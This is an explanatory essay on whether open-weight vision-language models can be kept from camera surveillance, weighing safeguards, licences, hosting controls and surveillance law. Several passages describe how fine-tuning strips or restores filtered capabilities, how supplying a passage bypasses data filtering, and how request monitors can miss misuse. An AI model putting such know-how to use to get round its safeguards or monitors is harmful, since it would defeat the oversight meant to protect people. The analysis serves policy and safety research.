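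Both are privacy measures for people who handle images. To limit an open model, they would have to keep working after an adversary retrained the encoder on labelled faces. Even then, they would prevent only part of the surveillance. With TrustCLIP, a simple classifier could still identify hair colour 89.9 percent of the time, down from 91.4. That is a good result for ordinary users, but hair colour also helps an officer follow someone whose face is hidden.

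*To See is Not to Learn* (2026) tests one protection against fine-tuning, using complete vision-language models, but the method protects data rather than weights. The owner of a set of pictures and captions alters them slightly before publication so that models fine-tuned on them learn little. This might help a photographer, but it would not help people on the street, because the agency owns the camera footage and has no reason to alter it.

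A proper test would involve blocking a capable open vision-language model from identifying or tracking individuals, letting outsiders retrain it, and then measuring what it can do. *MultiPriv* (2025) provides some of the material for such a test, with questions that check whether these models can re-identify people and piece together private facts about them. Most of the open models tested seldom refused to answer, whereas GPT-5 often refused.

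### Leaving material out of the training data

Data filtering leaves out the material from which a model would have learned an ability, rather than making the ability hard to relearn later. In the post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even when people trained it further.

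The experiment behind that statement concerned biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents about biology that somebody could misuse, such as papers on making viruses spread more easily.

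The researchers filtered the training data in two stages to save computing. They had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers on dangerous biology. Any document with fewer than two of those terms went straight into the training data. This step cleared more than 90 percent of documents and took almost no computing. A small classifier then read the remaining documents and discarded those it classified as dangerous, using less than one percent as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list had caught. This removed about 8 percent of the main training set, including a good deal of harmless science.

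The researchers tested the models with a public set of expert-written questions. The questions needed some cleaning, since a model could get 46 percent right by always choosing the longest of four answers. On the version hardest to guess, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On tests of other subjects and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. They had withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid its effect,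 but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

This is the best evidence that a limit in the weights can last, but such a limit may still be cheap to remove. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues admit that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether fine-tuning could be made expensive enough to deter people.

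Filtering can also be bypassed without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with the passage. They also tried teaching models false biology, and found no convincing sign that it worked better than filtering alone.

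By autumn 2026 the lead author had become more pessimistic. O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, which prevents learning but is not enough once attackers have the weights. In 2025 the weakness with supplied passages seemed minor, since someone who already had the right document gained little from a chatbot. Models can now greatly help even experts. O'Brien now thinks that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will not hold as models improve, and that a solution needs new science more than larger versions of known methods.

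Developers have begun to filter the training data of large models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model, before publishing the weights. The company removed cybersecurity material from the training data while trying to preserve the model's general programming skill. The model scored 81 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). It was still better at this than the previous Kimi model.

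For filtering, camera surveillance is probably more like hacking than biology. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when a developer can remove a whole field of science. They leave open whether it can remove a harmful ability closely tied to a useful one, and how well it carries over from text to images. Hacking is closely tied to programming, and Moonshot's filtering lowered hacking scores by less than ten points. Following a person through a crowd is probably tied at least as closely to describing what people in a video are doing.

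A developer could still try leaving out of the training data labelled faces, footage from overhead cameras, and videos that mark the same person in different places. The developer would then have to show that the model had become much worse at surveillance but not at ordinary video, and that it had not learned the same skill from holiday films and football matches. A reader of O'Brien's first account of the research had a similar worry about biology, that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge from everything else it knows.

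The weakness with supplied passages would be harder to overcome. The biology models failed when they had to rely on memory but succeeded when somebody gave them the text. An agency that analyses a camera feed always gives the model the footage, and it can add a photograph of the person it is looking for, so the model doesn't have to remember anyone.

Retraining a model for surveillance would probably also be easier than restoring its knowledge of dangerous viruses. Restoring that knowledge requires finding the right papers, and Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle even that is. A government with a network of street cameras records new training material every hour.

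## The view that release, licensing and hosting can be controlled

An agency cannot retrain a model without its weights, so some people want to restrict the supply. They want developers to publish weights more slowly and selectively, and websites, data centres and governments to check who gets access. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. Publishing the weights would come last, because nobody can undo it.

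Such controls can be useful even if they don't stop everyone. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, expects companies to follow a developer's terms even if the developer never enforces them, because company lawyers avoid risk. The terms may therefore affect agencies that buy their surveillance software from a company. An agency with its own computers and engineers has much less reason to fear breaking the terms, and nearly all these controls are hard to apply to it.

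### Holding back the weights

A developer can withhold a model's weights. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Meta also cited safety when it declined to publish the weights of Muse Spark in 2026, but it has since promised to release a version of the model, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

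Withholding a model keeps an agency from getting that model, but it is a poor general barrier because each company decides for itself what to release. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may publish, after very little testing, what another considers too dangerous to release. Withholding also does nothing about models people already have.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes staged release, a compromise in which a small group first sends requests to a model on the company's machines. The company then opens the model to the public and monitors how people use it. It may also let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights, which it publishes last, if at all. Until then, it can watch for misuse and revoke access.

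The Chinese company Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in roughly this way in 2026. Security partners it had vetted tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the weights followed once the safety evaluations were complete. The company describes the release in a framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three zones:

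- Green: the developer publishes the weights, having judged the risk acceptable even if people modify the model.
- Yellow: the developer stages the release, limits it to approved users or offers only hosted access.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A developer can judge a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place, but has to judge an open model by what a well-equipped team could make it do after retraining.

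The framework's red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and loss of control over AI, but not surveillance, so a model that is excellent at following people through a city could still fall in the green zone. Thinking Machines tested its open model, Inkling, for general misuse, help with weapons and hacking, treatment of vulnerable users and signs of scheming. It also tested the model on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with text, images and sound in 17 languages. A developer could write such pairs about camera footage, but the company doesn't mention having done so.

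Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling largely because it added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. A model that analyses footage no better than its published rivals will meet that standard, and so will the next such model. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over several releases that each look acceptable, and they want developers to review the trend.

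Staged release also works better against hackers than against surveillance. If a company gives defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, they can repair their systems before attackers get the model. People who walk past a camera have nothing to repair, so a delay helps them only if somebody uses the time to change the rules for the camera's owner.

A developer can also let only approved applicants download the weights. This lets outside researchers study a model while keeping anonymous users out, but Meta's first Llama leaked after being released this way. Tse and colleagues add that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for people who lack the skill to do it. A police force may not need a leaked copy, because it can apply under its real name and address and give law enforcement as its purpose. A developer who approves the application will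 not see how the force then uses the model.

### What the licences forbid

People who download weights get them under a licence. The common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow any use. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, forbid a list of uses, and one type, OpenRAIL, allows free use otherwise. Some companies write their own acceptable-use policies, which similarly forbid certain uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those licensed models, 12.1 percent had a licence that restricted uses and 61.5 percent had an ordinary open-source licence.

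The restrictions seldom mention surveillance. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in April 2024 and found 127 different forbidden uses. Only seven policies covered surveillance, fewer than covered political content or medical advice. Of the five developers Klyman names as restricting it in some form, only the research institute AI2 was publishing the weights of its main model. AI2 prohibited "military surveillance", which would not cover surveillance by a city police force. Google had a broader ban on "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", but its main model was closed.

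Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which covers models that take images, has a long list of prohibitions, but none mentions surveillance. The closest clause forbids users to collect or infer private or sensitive information about people, including their identity, unless they have a legal right to do so. This may restrain a private detective, but a police force acting under a statute probably has that right already, and a government that lacks it can pass a law granting it.

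The policy also forbids espionage, military use and the removal of safety measures, so an agency that retrained the model to stop refusing requests would break the terms. Meta can make exceptions. According to TechRadar, it has offered Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin.

Meta's terms do not license models that handle more than text to individuals who live in the European Union or companies based there. But they exempt people who use a finished product containing such a model, so a European police force could apparently buy that kind of product from an American company.

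Google used to attach stronger terms to its Gemma family of open models. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the older versions, require anyone who passes the model on to write the use restrictions into the next user's agreement. Google may restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise", and if it terminates the agreement, the user must delete every copy. On a server that Google cannot reach, deletion depends on the user complying. Disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, which have little power over a foreign interior ministry.

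In April 2026 Google dropped these terms for new versions. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announces the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 and promises developers they will not have to deal with "prescriptive terms of service". Other developers have also used Apache 2.0 for models that take images, including Inkling in July (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026) and a smaller model from Meta in August (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). McDuff and colleagues also list Alibaba's Qwen among the families without use restrictions. Qwen2.5 is one of the models that Chinese police reportedly ran on their own machines.

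Developers' reasons for leaving restrictions out of their licences are partly commercial. Klyman explains that a cautious legal department may tell its company to choose a model without restrictions, which gives developers who want business customers a reason to omit them. This undermines the best argument for licence restrictions, because the cautious companies that would obey them are also the most likely to choose a model without them.

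Developers still set limits on use when their own revenue is at stake. Willison reported that the Chinese company Moonshot requires businesses above a certain revenue to sign a separate agreement before using its Kimi K3 model commercially. Moonshot has a fair chance of enforcing this, because a large company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it. Limits are harder to enforce against an agency that runs a model on its own computers, because it doesn't advertise what it runs.

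### Whether anyone enforces them

No developer appears to have sued anyone for using open weights for surveillance or any other purpose that a licence forbade. The best-known alleged breach involved Llama, which Chinese military researchers reportedly used despite Meta's ban on military work. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as a sign that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms attached to them.

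Developers first have to notice a breach, and McDuff and colleagues regard the tools for this as severely lacking. Existing scanners can find a restricted model inside a published program, but they are less able to show what the program is being used for, and they cannot examine unpublished programs. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers who lose confidence in licences may try to make the model itself worse at forbidden tasks, which is the idea behind task blocking.

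A developer who noticed a breach of the licence might still lose in court. Most of these licences rest on copyright, and Klyman reports that lawyers are unsure whether copyright covers weights. Someone who receives a model under a RAIL may have no duty to enforce its terms against the next user, and the original developer may be unable to sue that user directly.

Licence terms often disappear when models are reused. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced 1.6 million models into about 140,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Licences written for AI models, which usually contain the use restrictions, survived in only 0.4 percent of cases where a project used a model that had one. Most projects offered everything under a permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) finds a similar shift among models adapted from other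 models, where looser terms tend to replace those of Gemma and Llama.

These are mostly paperwork failures, and the great majority of the projects are presumably harmless. But a company that builds a camera product from one of them may never learn that the original developer had forbidden anything. Jewitt and colleagues built a program that found a valid licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts, so careless users would be fairly easy to help, but a different remedy would be needed for an agency that knowingly ignores the terms.

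### Websites and hosting companies

Model-sharing sites could require downloaders to identify themselves and could remove models adapted for tracking people. Tse and colleagues expect sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope to do much of the checking once a developer has released the weights. That would make it harder for a small police force to find a ready-made surveillance model. But Klyman cites research showing that the sites struggle to enforce even their own rules across thousands of models, and an agency needs only one download.

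A company has far more control over a model when it hosts the model itself, because the requests pass through its computers. A reply in the forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question* explains that people who download Gemma 4 get a permissive licence, whereas people who use it through Google's servers must obey Google's list of prohibited uses. Google can therefore cut off a customer who uses Gemma 4 to follow people around a city, but not one who runs a private copy.

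Some hosts make customers responsible for complying with the terms of the models they offer, as Databricks does in *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*. To enforce those terms itself, a company that hosts models from many developers would have to apply a different list of restrictions to each developer's models or the strictest rule to all of them. In 2024, Klyman found little evidence that hosts were filtering requests on developers' behalf.

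Enforcement also reduces customers' privacy, because a host must monitor all its customers closely to catch those who spy on people. In China, regulations from 2023 require hosts to act against users' illegal activities by warning them or suspending the service. These activities include subverting state power, so hosts are more likely to report a dissident than to cut off the police.

An agency can avoid all of this by running the model itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the American government can install OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks with no connection to the company and no usage policy to negotiate. The limits on surveillance in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon don't apply to these models. The gpt-oss models handle only text, so they can't analyse camera feeds, but Inkling and Muse Glimmer accept images and have the same licence.

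### Checks on computers

An agency without its own machines has to rent them, and the rental company could ask who the customer is and what the machines are for. Such checks would matter most for the largest models, because few police forces own enough servers to run them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at AI2, estimates in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that a model with two trillion weights might need some 80 servers costing $100,000 a day. At the other extreme, Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run on a Mac or on a PC with a single graphics card, and no computing company can check everyone who buys one.

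*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should control chips, through controls built into the hardware, instead of trying to stop developers from publishing weights. Governments have had some success restricting centrifuges, which are large and difficult to make, but much less with encryption software, which anyone can copy. Model weights are more like encryption software. The paper also predicts that if developers stopped publishing weights, the problem would move to places that are harder to see.

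Tse and colleagues describe one version, in which the developer encrypts the weights and a graphics processor runs them only after receiving an authorised key. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. But it is the only proposal that might restrict a model's use on a computer the agency already owns, if the lock was built into the chip when the agency bought it.

Somebody would also have to hold the keys, and a government that wants to watch its citizens would be a poor choice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that governments could use such locks for censorship or repression. It proposes requiring several countries to agree before anyone activates a restriction, along with public logs, independent audits and powers that expire unless legislators renew them. Those conditions would make the locks safer, but also slower to use against a member government's own police.

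### Export controls

Governments have adopted export controls more readily than other forms of this approach. Amodei defends them in an essay quoted at length in the forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. He opposes selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party because it could use them to build a totalitarian state with AI.

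The post's counterargument is that China has built AI surveillance despite the existing controls, and that authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for it. The first point is hard to dispute. The post gives no example of the second, so it is unclear how much of this surveillance depends on language models. Chip controls might still limit how much footage a government can analyse, even if it has all the models it wants.

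The post also quotes Jennifer Lind, who wrote in Foreign Affairs that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to innovate. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as the leading American language models in 2025, although the company had trained it on a fraction of the chips its rivals typically used. Because DeepSeek published the weights, governments outside China could download the model too.

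### Why monitoring need not be perfect

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity on the blog Windows on Theory, makes the strongest case for hosted access. He discusses OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data about people in the United States. He thinks the wording of the contract matters less than how OpenAI enforces it. The company can run its own safeguards around the model and place its own engineers with the customer. He admits that no such system is perfect, but he thinks it doesn't have to be, "given the “mass” nature of mass surveillance".

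Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a monitor notices each forbidden request with probability *p*, and that a customer makes *n* of them. If each request has a separate chance of getting past the monitor, then:

- chance that the monitor misses them all = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A monitor that caught only one forbidden request in a thousand would almost certainly miss a stalker who made three, but the chance of it missing every request from an agency that made ten thousand would be less than one in 20,000. The provider can also look at all of a customer's requests together, since a customer who asks about the movements of half a city stands out even if each question looks innocent.

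The calculation's assumption that each request gives the monitor a separate chance to detect misuse is doubtful. If the monitor misses one request because the request resembles ordinary police work, it will probably miss the other ten thousand for the same reason. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless requests would also raise a thousand false alarms per million, and somebody with the right security clearance would have to read them. Barak himself expects the work to be difficult, because OpenAI has less experience with these uses and much of the material is classified.

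The provider must then be willing to act on what it finds, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives it a reason to hesitate. The agreement is also limited in scope. When Barak wrote, OpenAI was not working with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and the contract did not cover the FBI or the immigration police.

Barak's reasoning depends on OpenAI seeing the requests. If an agency runs an open model on its own computers, no provider can count its requests. The agency could keep a log, but it would be monitoring itself. A hosted system can therefore expose surveillance by a customer who has to use it, or who prefers it because the hosted model is better or easier to run.

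Barak also wants AI companies to treat the use of AI to collect, analyse or de-anonymise people's data on a mass scale as a risk on a par with hacking and biological weapons, and to measure it with tests. Developers of open models could make such a test part of staged release, and a model that did unusually well might stay on their servers for longer.

### Open models as insurance against the state

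Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers open weights a protection against government. In a conversation with Lambert on Interconnects, recorded in March 2026 as the government was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, Ball said he expects people to depend on AI for much of what they do, including exercising their freedom of speech. He thinks the government will want a say in it, partly for legitimate national security reasons and partly because people may use it to challenge those in power. Anyone who gets AI through a commercial relationship is exposed, because the government can regulate that relationship. Ball concludes that citizens need a form of AI that nobody can switch off, and he calls open weights "the insurance policy".

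Foreign officials have told him they share this worry. They fear that an American president, angry with Brazil for example, might disable the American models that Brazilian public services relied on. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights newsletter* welcomes new open models from Meta and Nvidia for a related reason: people under any government can download them and run them privately. The same issue reports on an exposed Chinese police database used to monitor foreigners.

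Ball doubts the insurance will be worth much soon. He thinks the gap between open models and the best American closed ones has been widening, and he is fairly pessimistic about open models for the next five years, though optimistic in the long run. Lambert worries about who will pay for them, since training costs keep rising and it is hard to earn money from something people can download for free. Ball also does not want open models to dominate. He told Lambert that a world in which models became interchangeable commodities would be bleak. By July he was working at OpenAI, and he warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

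At the start of their conversation, Lambert raises the objection that the Pentagon can also take an open model and use it for anything it wants. With cameras, the government benefits more than citizens do, because it owns the cameras and the databases of faces, and a model makes both more useful. A citizen with the same model on a laptop can write and organise without a company's permission but can't do much about street cameras. Still, keeping the weights closed would not make the two sides equal. Governments could go on buying from willing companies or training their own models, while most citizens would have only the access that a company and its regulators allowed them.

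People who oppose publishing near-frontier weights usually worry about other dangers, such as help with making a virus. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects that terrorists who used an open model to build a bioweapon would probably be caught, because far stronger AI systems would give governments unprecedented powers of surveillance. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, which quotes him, finds no other defence on offer and considers this one neither desirable nor achievable in time. The post values open models as a check on power and does not want to regulate them today. But Ball's insurance may carry its own risk, because if open models become dangerous enough, governments may use them to justify watching everyone.

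That is a serious reason to hold back models that could help with weapons, but a weaker reason to expect that doing so would reduce camera surveillance, because the police would keep the vision models they already have.

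## The view that the law should govern surveillance rather than models

A legislature can restrict how the police use vision models without taking the models away. Civil-liberties groups such as the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) have put most of their effort into rules of this kind. They think the harm comes from who watches whom and what happens to people as a result, so the rules should bind camera owners, police forces and buyers of data, whatever software they run.

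The EFF filed briefs supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, but it does not want people's privacy to depend on a company's refusal. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to a few powerful people at the military and an AI company privately negotiating how much surveillance everyone is exposed to. It blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws that would make those negotiations less important.

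Patel, who doubts that restricting models will help, also wants laws on how the government may use AI. But on the Dwarkesh Podcast he opposes a general AI regulator like the ones for nuclear energy or finance, which Anthropic has suggested as analogies. He thinks terms such as "threats to national security" are so vague that a future government could apply them to a model that refuses to help with surveillance. A law about models could then end up prohibiting such refusals.

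### What the civil-liberties groups want

In its 2019 report on robot surveillance, the ACLU proposes a long list of rules for software that analyses video. An agency could use the software only after a public assessment of its effects on civil rights and then approval by an elected body. The agency would need a narrow, stated purpose and could keep only the footage that purpose required. The software could not make decisions with legal consequences on its own. Government agencies could never use it to look for "suspicious" people among the general public or to collect identifiable data on a mass scale.

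These rules don't depend on how the software works, so they haven't needed rewriting, whereas a rule about models would have by now. The ACLU wrote them when most products could recognise only a fixed list of objects, but they apply just as well to an officer typing questions into a vision-language model.

The EFF goes further than the ACLU's list on automatic plate readers, which photograph every passing car and store its number plate with the time and place. It argues that police should need a warrant to search the records, and it advises local officials to shut the networks down. Some officials think a shutdown would hinder police too much. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) quotes Kirk Watson, the Democratic mayor of Austin, Texas, whose city ended its plate-reader contract in June 2025. Watson said the technology could have helped police find three suspects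 in a citywide shooting spree sooner.

The ACLU's newest proposals encourage police to use open models. Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, worry about companies such as Axon and Flock Safety, which store and analyse data for thousands of police departments. Documents obtained by a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, indicated that Flock employees regularly watched live feeds from the company's cameras, including some in the gymnastics area of a Jewish community centre. Stanley and Yu want police contracts to keep such data away from vendors. Departments could store it in encrypted form and analyse it on their own computers with open-source AI. Stanley and Yu think such local analysis should be "more than enough for any police needs".

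This conflicts with Barak's hope that an AI company could catch misuse by watching a customer's requests. A department that hides its footage from its vendor will probably hide its searches too. Stanley and Yu would rely on rules requiring council approval and public disclosure to control the department, so their proposal depends on how well those rules work.

### The legal tools

A ban is the simplest tool because nobody has to decide whether a particular search is justified. San Francisco forbade its own departments to use face recognition in 2019, but a ban like this covers only what its drafters thought to describe.

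A warrant requirement allows a search if a judge accepts the reason for it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before obtaining a person's location history from a phone company. Such a requirement works well when police are looking for one suspect, but badly for continuous monitoring, because they would have no particular person to name in the application.

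Limits on storage work even if nobody reviews individual searches, since no model can search footage that the police have deleted. New Hampshire has required its police to delete plate records within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are looking for or leads to an arrest or a citation. Other rules limit the linking of records, such as California's 2015 law on plate readers, which lets public agencies share their records only with other public agencies in the state.

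Procurement rules control what an agency may buy. A 2018 defence law bars US federal agencies from buying Hikvision surveillance cameras for public safety and other security purposes. Congress was worried about Chinese spying rather than Americans' privacy, but a city council could likewise refuse to pay for software that tracks pedestrians. Some cities have gone further and adopted laws, promoted by the ACLU, that require the police to get the council's permission before they deploy any surveillance technology.

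Audit logs record what the police do with the equipment. California's law requires anyone who operates plate readers to log the date of each search, the user, the plate or other search terms, and the purpose. A person harmed by a violation can sue whoever knowingly caused the harm and recover at least $2,500, but they first have to find out about the search.

Agencies can avoid many of these rules by outsourcing the work. Stanley and Yu report that police in New Orleans avoided the city's restrictions by relying on a private organisation for face recognition. The ACLU's 2019 list would prevent this by forbidding agencies to buy or use private video analysis that breaks the rules for government. Open models give agencies another way to avoid the rules, because an agency that downloads free software may never submit a purchase for council approval. A rule would have to cover the use of the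 software as well as its purchase.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union combined several of these tools in its AI Act of 2024, which it amended in July 2026. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans a number of practices in Article 5. These are the ones closest to camera surveillance:

- building or expanding face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage
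- sorting individuals by their biometric data, such as measurements of their faces, to infer their race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- scoring people on their behaviour over time, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
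- identifying people remotely in public places from live biometric data for law enforcement, with three exceptions

Live identification means comparing passers-by with a database without significant delay. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

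A country must pass its own law before using these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority then has to approve each use and limit its duration, area and targets. In an emergency, the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete everything if the application is refused. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and a match alone cannot justify a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

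Ireland and Denmark are partly exempt because they have opt-outs that affect the bans on certain police uses. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these bans rest on the EU treaty's data-protection article, while the other bans rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

The Act allows other uses but classes them as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. These uses include remote biometric identification that Article 5 does not ban, such as searching stored footage for a face, and police software used to profile suspects or assess the reliability of evidence. Police must generally seek approval for face searches of stored footage within 48 hours at the latest, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect.

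The July amendment postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas affected. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the original bans, which have applied since February 2025, remain in force. Until late 2027, police who search recorded footage for a face must therefore follow national law and the EU's data-protection rules, but not the AI Act's additional requirements.

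The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems, but the exemption ends when somebody puts one to a banned or high-risk use. A police force that downloads a free model and uses it for live face recognition is bound by the same rules as one that buys a commercial product. The ban on live identification covers only use, so it does not bind the developer for making or releasing the model.

The EU treated another danger differently. The July amendment banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban can apply to a system's supplier if the system's design makes such images a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The EU could have required suppliers of video models to guard against illegal tracking in the same way, but suppliers would have had trouble telling illegal tracking from a lawful search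 for a missing child.

The largest exemption covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. A system that a police force also uses against ordinary crime would not qualify. But an intelligence service could buy the same software, use it only for national security, and be exempt.

A less obvious gap concerns searches that vision-language models have made easy. The Act defines remote biometric identification as comparing a person's biometric data with data in a database. An officer who asks a model to follow a woman in a green coat, or to report anyone who hands over a bag, isn't making that comparison. The request therefore appears to fall outside the ban on live identification, although the officer may learn where the woman lives. Data-protection law still applies, and a court might decide that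 some descriptions of gait or build count as biometric data.

### American law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The main federal protection is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but courts apply it less strictly to information that people have given to a company. Under this third-party doctrine, the government generally needs no warrant for records held by a bank or phone company. Patel concludes that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal, because agencies can also buy such data in bulk.

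He slightly overstates the doctrine when he says that it leaves all data shared with third parties unprotected, because *Carpenter* made an exception for phone location records. But that exception concerns data that the government demands from a company, and agencies have continued to buy data from brokers. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. Camera records may soon be easier to combine with purchased data, since Stanley and Yu report that Flock plans to connect its system to brokers that offer "people lookup".

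The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have limited such purchases. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but it died in the Senate.

The most relevant ruling for cameras is *United States v. Jones* (2012), about a GPS tracker that police put on a suspect's car. The ACLU emphasises that a majority of the justices thought 28 days of continuous tracking violated the driver's reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. That reasoning could apply to a model that follows somebody across a city's cameras for a month. However, the court's formal ruling rested on the fact that police physically attached the tracker to the car, whereas a camera on a pole doesn't touch the property of the person it films. In November 2025 the EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose over warrantless searches of its licence plate records. California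 agencies had searched the city's database nearly four million times in about a year.

State and city laws fill some of the gaps, mostly for face recognition. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent, but it exempts state and local government. San Francisco's ban covers the city's police but not federal agents. Such laws may also not cover searches for clothing or behaviour, and no federal statute appears to deal specifically with AI video analysis.

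Private camera owners are harder to regulate in the United States than in Europe, because the First Amendment generally protects people who record what is in plain view in public. The ACLU still thinks Congress could ban large companies from deploying AI cameras on a mass scale, just as wiretapping laws already limit secret audio recording.

### What the search logs reveal

The best evidence of how such rules work comes from licence plate readers. Flock, their most prominent American supplier, lets police search one another's records across the country. Its system logs each search and the reason the officer typed in.

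The EFF used public-records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 of the agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Officers often gave only the word "protest" as the reason. In Tempe, Arizona, officers seem to have looked for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period, citing the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration. Other searches were easier to defend, such as the 22 that police in Wichita, Kansas, ran after a tip that somebody planned to harm people during protests.

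Another log entry, from Johnson County, Texas, read "had an abortion, search for female". That search reached 83,345 cameras. The police described the case as a search for a missing person, but the EFF obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and had asked prosecutors about possible charges. Without the log, outsiders would have had less reason to doubt the police account.

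Some uses are petty. According to the EFF, school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 for which the stated reason was checking where pupils lived, more than half of all their searches. In 2019 the ACLU predicted that cheap automated surveillance would lead authorities to enforce rules that nobody had thought worth an officer's time.

None of this required a vision-language model. The officers used software that reads number plates and recognises a car's make and colour, so refusals by the newest AI models would not have prevented any of it. This is strong evidence for the civil-liberties groups' claim that rules should apply to how the technology is used, but weaker evidence that their rules work, since the police ran most of these searches with logging already in place.

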